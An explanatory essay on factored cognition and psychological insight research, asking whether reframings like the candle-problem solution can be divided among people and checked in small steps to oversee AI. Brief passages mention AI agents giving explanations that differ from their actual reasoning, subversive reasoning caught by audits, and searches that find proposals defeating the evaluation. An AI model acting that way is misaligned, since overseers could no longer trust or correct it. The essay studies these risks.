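# Whether reasoning that depends on insight can be split into short steps that people can check

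## What factored cognition and insight are

Factored cognition means doing a hard thinking task by dividing it into small subtasks, each of which a worker can solve without knowing the whole. Researchers developed it while looking for ways to oversee AI systems more capable than their overseers. Insight means solving a problem by coming to see it differently, often suddenly and after getting stuck. Psychologists have studied it in experiments for about a century. Some plans for overseeing AI depend on dividing hard reasoning into pieces small enough for a person to judge, and it is not obvious that solutions reached by insight can be divided this way.

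### Dividing a thinking task

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes reasoning broken into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought is a research organisation that later tested the idea on groups of people. A worker can complete a self-contained subtask without seeing the larger problem, so someone working on a piece of a hard physics problem need not know that it has anything to do with physics. In most divided work, people do know what the whole project is. Engineers who design a car's battery know that they are building a car, and they can ask the engineers who design its steering about their part. Factored cognition removes that shared knowledge.

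Suppose a village council wants to know whether to repair its footbridge or replace it, whichever costs less over the next thirty years. One person receives the question and has fifteen minutes. She does no research on bridges. She writes smaller questions, hands each to somebody else and waits for short answers, and some of those people write smaller questions in turn. With invented figures, the tree looks like this:

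- Which costs less over thirty years, repair or replacement?
  - What does it cost to repair a 20-metre steel footbridge, and how long does the repair last? (40,000 pounds, ten years.)
    - What does a contractor charge to strip and repaint the steel?
    - What does new decking cost?
  - What does a new bridge cost, and how long does it last? (150,000 pounds, sixty years.)
  - Which is less, three payments of 40,000 or one of 150,000? (The three payments.)

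The person at the top reads the answers and reports that repair is cheaper. The person who compared the payments didn't know they were for a bridge, and anyone who can multiply can confirm the comparison. Confirming it is a local check, which is a judgement that one step is sound, made by someone who sees that step and little else.

Ought uses a thought experiment to explore how far such a tree could go. You have fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants, each as capable and motivated as you are. They also get fifteen minutes each, but they work so fast that you receive their answers immediately. Each assistant has a hundred assistants too. If everyone uses every helper once, 10,101 people do about 2,500 hours of thinking in total, more than a working year, though nobody thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. One more layer brings the total to roughly 250,000 hours. The thought experiment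 doesn't settle whether 2,500 hours divided this way are worth as much as 2,500 hours of one person's thinking.

Amplification is the general term for making a reasoner more capable by letting it hand subquestions to many copies of itself or to a model. Nobody has a hundred instant assistants, so the plan is to train them. Distillation means training one model to quickly reproduce the answers of an amplified system. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to the plans of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a round of training that starts with an agent whose behaviour people trust. Many copies of this agent work together on a question, forming a group that is slow and expensive but more capable than any single copy. Researchers then train a new agent, partly to predict what the group would do and partly on rewards that the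 group helps to set. The new agent should be stronger than the original but weaker than the group, and it serves as the assistant in the next round. While the group is still stronger, it can also audit the new agent by examining its reasoning in depth at random moments and penalising anything subversive.

Christiano described an ideal that repeated rounds of imitation would approach. A man called Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. This is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it is useful because it removes the limits of money and speed and leaves only the question of what a tree of copies could work out. The time each copy gets affects how much of the thinking must be divided, since people with a year each could do most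 of their hard thinking alone, while people with ten minutes each would have to divide nearly all of it.

Short steps are appealing because an overseer, the person or AI-assisted person who judges an AI system's work, may be much less capable than the system. In a later primer under the same title, Ought contrasts two ways of building such systems. People can train a system end to end and supervise only its final results, or they can build it on divisions of the task that they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. An overseer who could never judge a thousand-page engineering argument as a whole may well be able to tell whether one line follows from the two before it. If every line passes, and the lines add up to the conclusion, the overseer can vouch for the whole argument. This depends on the lines being the system's real reasons. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* concedes that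 nothing guarantees an agent's explanations match its actual thinking. The hope is that honest explanations will be the easiest ones to give under thorough questioning.

In the footbridge example, every answer in the tree can be correct and the council may still be making a mistake, because after thirty years the new bridge would have half its life left and the old one would need another repair. Any error would be in how the council framed the question, which splitting the question into short steps does not address.

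### Getting stuck and seeing the problem differently

Psychologists have studied how people represent problems and how they correct poor representations. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, treat a problem as a gap between the present state and a desired one that the person has no ready method for crossing. Working out 3 × 4 is a problem for a seven-year-old learning to multiply, but not for most adults. The problem space consists of the states a solver could reach, the moves between them, a way to judge progress, and a strategy for choosing the next move.

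The rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle supply nearly all of this. Three disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle is also very easy to divide among workers. The largest disk cannot move until the two above it are out of the way, so one worker could move those two to the middle peg in three moves without knowing that a third disk exists. A second worker then moves the largest disk, and a third moves the other two on top of it, which solves the puzzle in seven moves, the minimum possible.

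Most problems come with fewer rules, and the solver fills in the rest without noticing. A representation is the way a solver encodes a problem, including what counts as an object, a permitted move and the goal. The classic demonstration of how much the representation matters is the candle problem, which most accounts credit to the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker. The solver finds a candle, some matches and a box of tacks on a table, and has to fix the candle to the wall so that it burns properly and does not drip on the table.

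A textbook chapter on *problem solving* mentions two common first ideas, pinning the candle to the wall with the tacks and melting some of the wax to use as glue. Neither these ideas nor variations on them work, and many people eventually stop. They have reached an impasse, the state in which a solver has run out of promising moves under the current representation. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, attribute impasses to past experience. What the solver already knows shapes the first representation, which determines the solutions the solver will consider. If none of those solutions works, searching harder among them will not help.

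The way out is to stop seeing the box as part of the tacks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A candle, matches, a box of tacks | A candle, matches, loose tacks, an empty box |
| Moves | Pin the candle, glue it with wax | Also: empty the box, tack it up, stand something on it |
| Goal | Make the candle stick to the wall | Put a shelf on the wall and stand the candle on it |

The remaining steps are quick and easy enough for a child. *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*, a psychological case study that uses Duncker's puzzle, lists them: empty the box, tack it to the wall, light the candle, and use melted wax to hold the candle in place on the box. The change from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one is restructuring, or reframing, which means changing the representation so that new moves or a new goal become available. In an example from Knoblich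 and colleagues, someone who has to get through a locked door in an emergency may do better to give up the assumption that the door must stay undamaged, and look for an axe instead of a key.

To test whether people fail at the candle problem because of how they see it or because they lack some piece of knowledge, Duncker changed the layout. When he put the tacks beside the box instead of inside it, people became more likely to use the box as a support. Frank and Ramscar (2003), in *How do Presentation and Context Influence Representation for Functional Fixedness Tasks?*, found a similar effect by underlining words in a written version of the task, which they gave to 68 Stanford undergraduates. With plain text, 23% used the box as a shelf. With the phrases "candle", "book of matches" and "box of tacks" underlined, 55% did, and with the five nouns underlined separately, 47% did. The underlining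 added no new facts, since every version included the word "box". The groups were small, around two dozen people each if the split was even, and in a follow-up it made little difference whether the underlining fell on "box" alone or on every relevant noun except "box". So the experiment is decent evidence that people are held back by how they represent the problem, but poor evidence about which part of that representation has to change.

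Insight is reaching a solution through restructuring, often suddenly and with an "Aha!" feeling. Psychologists disagree about where its boundary lies and whether restructuring takes a special mental process or only ordinary search. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, finds that studies of people usually characterise insight by an impasse, a restructuring and the "Aha!" feeling, but that the need for an impasse is in dispute. Friedlander and Fine (2018), in *The Penny Drops*, give some reason to doubt that need. They report that highly skilled anagram solvers saw the answer immediately in 47% of their solutions. Another 27% came with insight after the solvers had tried combinations without success, and 26% came from working through likely combinations without any sudden insight.

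Friedlander and Fine conclude that insight depends on how the solver approaches a puzzle, not just on the puzzle itself. This matters for dividing the work because a methodical person who lists everything on the table, including containers, and asks what each item could hold up may arrive at the shelf without any "Aha!". Friedlander and Fine also separate the feeling of insight into suddenness, surprise, happiness and certainty. The solver's certainty is of little use to an overseer because it is not a step that anyone else can inspect.

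### Three questions about a reframing

If the person at the top of a tree of helpers is given the candle problem, she may see a candle, matches and some tacks but overlook the box that holds the tacks. She then asks one helper how deep a tack must go to hold up a candle and another how well warm wax sticks to plaster. Both answers are correct, but neither helps her. If she had asked what one can make with tacks and a small empty box, a helper might have answered "a shelf" within seconds, but she would have had to notice the box before she could ask. But if she followed a routine in which a helper always lists every object separately, the box would be on the list without anyone having had an insight. Can people who each do one small, self-contained subtask find a reframing?

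Once somebody has the idea and writes it down, there is a separate question of whether people who each see a small part of the plan can confirm that it works. In the candle problem, much of this checking looks easy. One person can judge whether a tack will go through the side of the box, and another can judge whether the tacked box will hold the candle.

Those judgements leave out the reduction claim, which is the claim that solving the reframed problem also solves the original one. In the candle problem, the reduction claim is that if the candle stands burning on a box tacked to the wall, then it is fixed to the wall and does not drip on the table. This is partly a physical matter, since the box has to catch the wax. It also depends on whether the instructions meant that standing on a shelf counts as being fixed to the wall, and that the box may be used. Experimenters accept both. For example,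 *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?* describes a scoring rule under which an answer counts as correct when the participant attaches the candle as instructed and has realised that the box can serve as a platform.

Reduction claims vary widely in how firmly people can settle them. Öllinger and Goel retell the story of the young Gauss, who had to add the numbers from 1 to 10 and regrouped them as five pairs that each make 11. His reduction claim is that the pairs have the same total as the list, which is true because every number belongs to exactly one pair. They put planning a meal for a guest at the other extreme, where the constraints are negotiable and there are better and worse outcomes but no correct one. A cook who turns "give her a good dinner" into "impress her" also makes a reduction claim, but no one can settle it by arithmetic.

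A reduction claim can also be false when every other step is sound. A solver trying to fix the candle to the wall might decide that the box is a drip tray, then empty it, melt some wax into it, stand the candle in the wax, and push the box against the wall. Each instruction is sound on its own, the candle burns, and the table stays clean, but the candle is not fixed to the wall. A checker who sees only "stand the candle in the wax" has no reason to object, whereas one who sees the original task beside the new one will object immediately. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the same failure in a company: one group of agents, working to raise YouTube's revenue, settles on raising its views, and another group, which knows only about views, counts every view three times. Showing that checks of one step at a time confirm good reframings does not show that they would catch wrong ones, because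 the checks might pass nearly everything.

There are at least three positions on these questions. The first is that small subtasks can reach a reframing, given enough of them and a good scheme for assigning them. The second is that some insights can't be divided, because a single mind has to hold the whole problem while its picture of that problem changes. The third is that only the checking should be divided, so that a person or a model finds the insight by any method and other people then examine the result in parts.

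## The case that small subtasks can reach a reframing

Paul Christiano has made the fullest case that people with a few minutes each could together find a reframing. Much of it appears in his replies to *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique of his plans by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky doubts that any number of helpers who only get as far as learning algebra could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano accepts that dividing the work can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like, but this doesn't worry him much, because he expects that even people with little time will "eventually converge to good enough answers".

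### Many short turns in place of one long one

In the discussion, Christiano asks a doubter whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, would fail to match one scientist who works for a year. Together they have about 1,900 times as long as she does, so they could spend nearly all of it reading notes and repeating old mistakes and still have as much useful time as she has. He also sketches how a group might divide a large scientific problem. One person lists possible approaches, and others list the constraints each approach has to meet and the steps it would take. Others build models of whatever the approach depends on by comparing several hypotheses with many observations, and one person can make each comparison.

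The doubter accepts this for scientists with a week each, but not for ten million scientists with ten minutes each. In a week, a newcomer can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add something. Nobody could learn it in ten minutes, so people would be following rules they didn't understand.

Christiano replies that no single person has to learn it all. A group can divide up a theory, with each person responsible for a different constraint it has to satisfy. He thinks a group can do this with anything that people can write down formally, including calculus. On this account, experts use intuition to reach conclusions that people could also reach by following the formal rules, only much more slowly. This is a good argument about using a theory, but it helps less with inventing one, because a group that doesn't have calculus yet has no rules to divide up.

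*Paul's research agenda FAQ* tries to show that enough time would close the gap between weaker and stronger thinkers. Suppose that somebody with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes a thinker a hundred times slower. Somebody with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a weaker thinker would eventually find the proof, which is the point in dispute.

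Christiano says he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far people can decompose cognitive work. He wants to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expect different results and running the tests. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break down even Yudkowsky's neural-network example, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. On hard tasks, ordinary people would at first answer some parts of the reasoning, called stubs, by thinking in the usual way. Anyone who doubted a stub could challenge it, and the group would then work it out in small steps. When a reader asked about the demonstrations two years later, Christiano said progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

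### Asking somebody for the reframing

For a group to invent something, it has to divide up the work of having ideas as well as the work of working out the details. According to the FAQ, every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller and easier ones. In its example of a hard mathematics problem, one task is to think of possible approaches, and another is to try each approach and treat any new problem it produces in the same way. The first task can be divided further by having a helper take one feature of the problem and ask whether they have ever solved anything else that had it.

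The same approach works on an impasse. A solver who is stuck on the candle problem can send a helper the instructions and a list of failed attempts, and ask, "What am I assuming?" The helper might answer that the solver assumes the candle has to touch the wall, the tacks have to go through the candle, and the box is only there to hold the tacks. A second helper checks whether the instructions state each assumption. Nothing in the instructions requires the box to hold tacks, so that assumption goes on a list of ones to try dropping. The second helper only has to read carefully, and the first may have listed the assumptions without seeing how the box could help.

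Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, suggests that a subproblem is worth handing over if its answer is short, counting only the information that matters to the larger problem. A player who has thought about a chess position for an hour has many half-connected ideas that nobody could summarise. The question "How good is it to move the bishop to e5?" may also take a lot of work, but the whole answer could be "terrible". Harth makes the same point about software. Three teams can write a 900,000-line program in parts of 300,000 lines, and if each team needs only a short description of how its part connects to the others, its job is barely harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program.

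By this measure, the reframings in laboratory puzzles look like excellent subproblems. "The box could be a shelf" is six words, and a solver who receives them needs nothing else from the helper's thinking. A reframing that introduces a new theory does much worse, because it may take a textbook to explain. The measure also doesn't reflect difficulty, since a six-word answer can take years to find.

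Harth goes further and claims that people already understand problems by working through subproblems. Someone who can't see the answer to 12 × 17 will think of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. His other example is choosing a present for a friend. You ask what her hobbies are and think of some equipment she could use, but she would choose better equipment herself. So you ask what she would like but knows less about than you do. That second question changes the goal, and it came from an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. If one person's thinking is already a series of small questions, a group might be able to ask them too. But Harth doubts that a tree of people could keep such a series going, because each new question depends on what the asker has understood so far.

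### A written routine for noticing what people overlook

The psychologist Tony McCaffrey tested a routine that helps people reframe problems. In *Innovation Relies on the Obscure* (2012), he argues from historic inventions and laboratory puzzles that people who solve such problems discover at least one feature that others rarely notice. A blog post about the paper (Bownds, 2012) describes one of the puzzles, in which the solver has to fasten two heavy steel rings together using only a long candle, a match and a two-inch steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings, so the solver has to notice that the wick is a piece of string that can tie them together.

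McCaffrey's generic-parts technique consists of two questions, which the solver keeps asking while drawing a tree of an object's parts. The first is "Can this be decomposed further?", and if it can, the solver adds the smaller parts to the tree. The second is "Does this description imply a use?", and if it does, the solver replaces the description with one based on material and shape. The solver stops when no description at the bottom of the tree implies a use. For the candle, the important branch looks like this:

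- Candle
  - Wax
  - Wick (this implies burning, so describe it again)
    - String (this implies tying, so describe it again)
      - Long, interwoven, fibrous strands

Somebody who has never heard of the rings could draw this tree, so drawing it is a self-contained subtask. The remaining steps are easy. *Find Innovation Where You Least Expect It* (2015), an article by McCaffrey's team, reports that almost everyone who hears a wick described as a string recognises that it could tie things together. People then have little trouble getting the wick out, for example by scraping off the wax on the edge of the cube.

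To test the technique, the team gave two groups of students eight puzzles that are hard because people see objects only in terms of their usual uses. The group told to try their best solved 49% of the puzzles on average, just under four each, and the group first taught the technique solved 83%, or 6.64 each. The paper's abstract reports the relative gain, 67% more problems solved; the difference is 34 percentage points. *BrainSwarming, blockchain, and bioethics* (Vazirani, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) gives the effect size as 1.59 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 94% of the untrained ones.

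This effect is very large for such a simple routine, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one elsewhere. The team chose puzzles with the kind of obstacle that the technique removes. The untrained students also received no substitute lesson, so part of the gain could have come from practice or from the hint that the answer lay in some overlooked part. *An Experimental Comparison of Approaches to Training Insight* included a placebo group, but it tested a different form of training in restructuring. That training worked better than both the placebo and practice in producing many ideas, but only when the instructions were verbal.

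The experiment is good evidence that a routine can replace a sudden insight. Its bigger limitation for factored cognition is that each student worked alone with the whole puzzle in view, so it doesn't show whether one person could describe the candle, another the cube, and a third combine their answers.

The technique also deals only with objects, while some wrong assumptions are about the goal. Vazirani and colleagues combine it with a method called BrainSwarming, in which a group writes the goal at the top of a page and the available resources at the bottom, then refines both until they meet. In their example, a truck is wedged under a low bridge. The group refines "free the truck" to "lower the truck" and lists the truck's parts, including its suspension. Loading the truck with rocks would compress the suspension and lower the truck, which might free it. Nobody needs to have the whole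 idea at once, because one person can refine the goal while another lists the parts.

They also tried the combination on an abstract problem, how blockchain records could serve ethical aims in medicine, and produced 100 ideas. Where a resource had no physical parts, they divided up its name, dictionary definition or etymology, so that "encryption" became "hidden" and "inside". They had no comparison group and left evaluating the ideas to later work. So there is much less evidence for abstract problems than for physical problems like those with candles and string.

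### What it costs to try thirty assumptions

Suppose that helpers have listed 30 assumptions behind a failed approach, and nobody knows which are wrong. They can drop one or more assumptions, look for a solution without them, and try another combination if they don't find one. If only one assumption is wrong, this takes at most 30 trials. If three are wrong and the helpers have to drop them all together, it takes up to 4,060 trials, the number of ways to choose three assumptions from 30. The table shows how quickly the work grows if each trial takes fifteen minutes.

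| Assumptions dropped together | Combinations to try | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7.5 hours |
| Three | 4,060 | About 1,000 hours |
| Six | 593,775 | About 148,000 hours |

The candle problem is in the top row because dropping the assumption about the box is enough to solve it. Even the bottom row, at about 74 working years, would fit within the 250,000 hours of Ought's larger imaginary tree. In principle, a group could therefore reach a reframing that needs six changes at once without anyone having an insight. This assumes that fifteen minutes is long enough to tell whether a trial has worked, which it usually wouldn't be for a serious scientific problem.

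Searching can't drop an assumption that nobody has listed. If the helpers never write down that the box is only packaging, they can run all 593,775 trials and still not think of the shelf. A longer list would be less likely to miss such an assumption, but it would require many more trials. With 60 assumptions instead of 30, there are about 50 million ways to drop six, or 84 times as many. McCaffrey's two questions help because they give people a methodical way to list the assumed uses of physical things. There is no equally well-tested routine for listing other kinds of assumptions.

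A long search also gives the people who judge the trials more chances to make a mistake. Christiano says that a group can simulate creative insight by brute force, generating many proposals and evaluating each one. He warns that such a powerful search may turn up a proposal that defeats the evaluation instead of solving the problem. Ordinary errors also add up. If the evaluators wrongly accept one bad trial in 10,000, the search through 593,775 combinations will produce about 59 false solutions.

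*Amplification Discussion Notes*, a record of questions put to Christiano, suggests drawing proposals from the answers a human would be likely to give, since those should be safer or easier to evaluate. This would also shorten the search. But a reframing is often an answer people are unlikely to give, so a search that stays close to likely answers could miss it.

### Learning what to try first

Christiano's reply to the concern about how much work the search takes is that nobody has to run the whole tree each time. The group does the slow search on problems where it has time for it, and records which dropped assumptions led to solutions. Researchers then train a model to predict those successes from the problem alone, which is called distillation. On the next problem, the model can rank the 30 assumptions so that the group starts with the most promising. If all the wrong assumptions are among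 the model's first eight, the group can find a set of three in at most 56 trials instead of 4,060, and a set of six in at most 28 instead of 593,775.

In the next round of training, the model's answers to the helpers' questions replace whole branches of the tree. Christiano therefore thinks a wasteful tree mainly adds rounds of training and has little effect on how much work each round takes.

His precedent, which he discusses in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), is a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017), which built the program, describes a loop of the same kind. The program started with an untrained neural network and chose its moves by combining the network with a search through possible moves. DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, then put it back into the search. The finished program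 won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated a human champion.

This shows that training can compress an enormous search into something quick. Go is a favourable case, though, because the rules always determine who has won. When a group drops an assumption about a real problem, people have to judge whether the result is a solution, and the model will learn their mistakes too. It will also learn from whichever reframings the early searches happened to find, so it may rank an assumption that has never mattered before so low that in practice nobody will try dropping it.

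Distillation also removes some of the steps that made the search readable. In the slow version, an overseer can look up what happened when the group dropped assumption 17, and who decided to try it. The trained model just ranks assumption 17 first. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Jang (2026), a specialist in neural networks, calls it "very mysterious" that a ten-layer network can stand in for such a deep search of the game. The FAQ acknowledges the same difficulty in Christiano's plan. The distilled models don't have to think the way the tree does, and getting them to explain their thinking in terms people can follow is a major open problem.

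When the search succeeds, the overseer may not need to know why the model suggested dropping assumption 17, because they can examine the trial in which the group dropped it. The model's reasons matter more when the search fails. An overseer who sees 28 unsuccessful trials can't tell whether the problem has no solution or the model ranked a crucial assumption last. Christiano's idea of challenging a stub could help, because the overseer could ask a group of people to work out in small steps whether assumption 4 should have been ranked so low. The overseer could read the group's reasons, but they might be unrelated to the model's.

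## The case that some insights cannot be divided

Christiano's plan needs helpers who can list the right assumption or ask the right question without understanding the whole problem. Critics have given four reasons to think this is sometimes impossible. An insight may require a concept that no helper has time to learn. It may come from mental steps that nobody can observe, and so nobody can assign them to helpers. It may depend on one person knowing several things at once. And choosing how to divide a problem may already require the insight that the division was meant to produce.

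### Concepts that take longer to learn than anyone has

The neural-network method in Yudkowsky's challenge to Christiano is Hessian-free optimization. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it makes fewer errors. The simplest methods use slopes, which measure how much the error changes when each weight goes up slightly. Slopes show which way to adjust each weight but not how far, because they can change as the weights change. Curvature is how fast the slopes change, and the Hessian is a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries, too many to work with.

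Hessian-free optimization gets what it needs without writing out the table. If *w* is the current list of weights and *v* is a direction in which they might move, you can measure the slopes at *w*, move a tiny distance ε along *v*, and measure them again:

Hessian × *v* ≈ (slopes at *w* + ε*v* − slopes at *w*) / ε

A series of products like this is enough to choose a good step.

Yudkowsky imagines helpers who each work for one day in total, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. Any of them could do the subtraction and division in the formula. But to come up with the formula, someone must know what curvature is, why it would help, and why computing the full table is impractical. Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no everyday equivalent. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no picture that would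 let an engineer without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. Even if one existed, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The argument assumes that inventing the method requires understanding calculus, that nobody can gain that understanding in a day, and that people who each have only a day can't have it jointly. If all three are true, the group can succeed only by following a procedure that invents the method for them and that none of them understands. Yudkowsky compares the group's members to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

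Christiano rejects the third premise because he thinks a group can divide up a theory by its constraints. Yudkowsky also doubts that extra time would be enough. Suppose that a network plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Researchers train a copy to jump straight to the state that the first network reaches after 100 steps, run the copy for another 200 steps, and repeat. This resembles how DeepMind trained its Go program, except that the training never uses the results of games, only the network's own evaluations of its moves. If running the network for longer eventually stops improving those evaluations, more rounds of training won't help either.

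Christiano expects people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually, but Yudkowsky isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. Neither offers direct evidence.

Current language models already know calculus, so it wouldn't be an obstacle for a group of them as it is in Yudkowsky's example. They would face the same obstacle with a concept that nobody has formed yet and that takes longer to learn than one helper's turn. Many reframings don't need a new concept, though, as in the candle problem, where everybody who fails already knows what a shelf is.

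### Mental steps that nobody can observe

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for solving problems in sudden flashes that he couldn't explain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes such flashes as the hard cases for factored cognition, and Alex Zhu bases an argument on them in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019).

Both use the same story. A friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* have the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, an expression in which each denominator contains another fraction, and it solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He asked himself which one, and it came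 to mind.

Other people can get to the same place on paper. The numbers to the left add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which rearranges to

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1

So (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) must be very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that root is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), and cutting it off after more and more terms gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The last one gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, and the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

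A group could have found that answer without any insight. There are about 450 possible street lengths, so 450 helpers could each take one, work out *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and test whether it is a square number. The helper with 288 would succeed, but none would discover the continued fraction. The story is a good example of a reframing that a simple search would miss. It doesn't show that no group could reach that reframing, because the derivation above consists of short steps, and a helper who knew the standard method for equations of this kind could supply the hardest step.

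Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and Zhu knows of no later mathematician who has reasoned in Ramanujan's style. Zhu sees no reason to expect that spelling out reasoning in words would reproduce the intuitions behind those results.

Harth thinks everybody's mind works this way. When you read "5 × 8", you know the answer without seeing how your brain produced it, and the same is true of catching a ball. He calls such tasks primitives, meaning that the brain completes them in a single step as far as the thinker can tell. Ramanujan's primitives included problems that most people couldn't solve in a month. On this view, people call something intuition when they can't explain afterwards how they got the result, whatever the brain did to get it. A helper can't delegate part of a primitive because she doesn't know what its parts are.

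A group can then either manage with the primitives its members already have or help them acquire new ones, which usually takes talent and long experience. Harth doubts that mastering a field literally takes the popular figure of 10,000 hours, but anything in that range is far too long for a helper with fifteen minutes. Researchers could start with copies of an expert, but the copies would not have time to add much to what she can do.

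The best reply is that a group can reach the same answer by different steps. In Harth's own example, a mathematician just knows that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while other people get there by doubling. Doubling is slower, and what matters is how much slower. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano hopes that a group with some fixed multiple of a program's computation could know everything useful that the program knows. Wei Dai, who has written extensively on AI safety, doubts this in a comment on Zhu's essay. If an AI system proved theorems the way Ramanujan did, he expects that a group would have to work out how the system operates and then copy its reasoning. That could mean untangling an opaque algorithm and developing a new theory of why it works, so the group's work could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the system. With a fixed multiple of ten, the group would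 need ten million steps to match a program that takes a million. If the group's steps grew with the square of the program's, it would need a trillion.

Christiano replied that an overseer needs to know which facts a system has picked up, which requires less than understanding everything the system does. His example is linear regression, a standard way of fitting a straight line to data. Running it is much easier than choosing a good line by hand, but he thinks it probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to avoid being deceived by a system they already have, but it is less help to a group that wants to come up with Ramanujan's ideas without him.

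### Knowledge that has to be in the same room

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, pictures understanding as a huge number of small routines, each inactive until a situation comes up where it is useful. In a comment on one of Harth's essays, he gave the example of a programmer who relies on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule is slightly wrong, but it works for her because she remembers the exceptions when they matter. A file path reminds her of one, and code that draws windows and buttons reminds her of another.

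He compares this to a meeting where you sit quietly until somebody suggests an idea that failed when you tried it last week, and then you interrupt. In factored cognition, you would present your report and leave. If the idea came up an hour later, nobody in the room would know that it had failed.

This matters for reframing because a new view of a problem makes old facts relevant. In the candle problem, a helper might report early on that the box is made of thin card. This seems useless while everyone is trying to pin the candle to the wall, but it becomes important once somebody thinks of using the box as a shelf. Thin card is easy to tack up but may not hold much weight. By then, the helper who knew about the card has gone, and the person who thought of the shelf may never have seen the report.

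Byrnes also draws on his experience on engineering teams. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, or to find out that the customer never needed what the specification required. He thinks a project would collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

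One way to answer him is to use a stronger version of HCH, in which a person can consult the same helper repeatedly and can tell others how to reach that helper. Whoever thinks of the shelf could then ask every earlier helper, "Do you know anything that affects this?" In Ought's imaginary tree of 10,101 people, sending everyone 100 new ideas would mean about a million messages. Reading them at a minute each would take almost 17,000 hours, roughly seven times as long as the tree's original work. That is a lot of work, but not an absurd amount for a group of AI copies, and Harth thinks the stronger version does deal with missing context.

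Reading is probably the smaller difficulty, though. A helper who reads "we might use the box as a shelf" can easily see that the thickness of the card matters. An engineer who has seen only the specification of one laser may not recognise that a proposed change to an algorithm affects it. To interrupt usefully, she needs much of the shared understanding that Byrnes's colleagues spent their time building. So his argument is weak where the relevance of facts is obvious, as in most laboratory puzzles, and strong for designs in which almost every part affects the others.

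### Choosing where to divide

To divide a problem, someone has to decide where one subproblem ends and the next begins. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks people are generally bad at this. One of his examples is a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and whose lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that a business owner who was also a contract expert would write a much better one. He has seen the same advantage in product designers who can program and customers who understand mortgages. He sees no good general method for closing these gaps in knowledge, although people have long had strong financial reasons to find one.

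Wentworth published the argument as a deliberately uncharitable rant and says that his considered views are kinder. He grants that production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods divide work well, and he is much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he argues that overseeing AI this way would require nearly every important problem to divide well, including all the subproblems. If a solution depends on 500 separate divisions, each with an independent 99% chance of being good, there is less than a 1% chance that all 500 are good. The group would have to notice the bad ones and start those parts again.

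Problems that need reframing are also likely to be divided badly because people choose the subproblems while they still have the wrong representation. Someone who has overlooked the tack box, for example, asks her helpers about warm wax. Harth suspects that most of the work of thinking is working out the next useful subproblem, and that this part can't be divided. When he gets stuck, he needs another angle from which to ask a question more than he needs an answer to one.

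He illustrates this with a simple model. People who understand a problem better ask better questions, so he assumes that each answer increases the asker's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*. After *t* questions, her understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ. If *c* is one tenth, a problem that requires a thousandfold increase takes 73 questions. A helper who has time for only 50 will reach about a 117-fold increase, even if every answer she receives is perfect. One person thinking alone might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, because she has to answer it herself in a few seconds. But she isn't limited to 50 questions, so she can reach the thousandfold increase after about 69,000.

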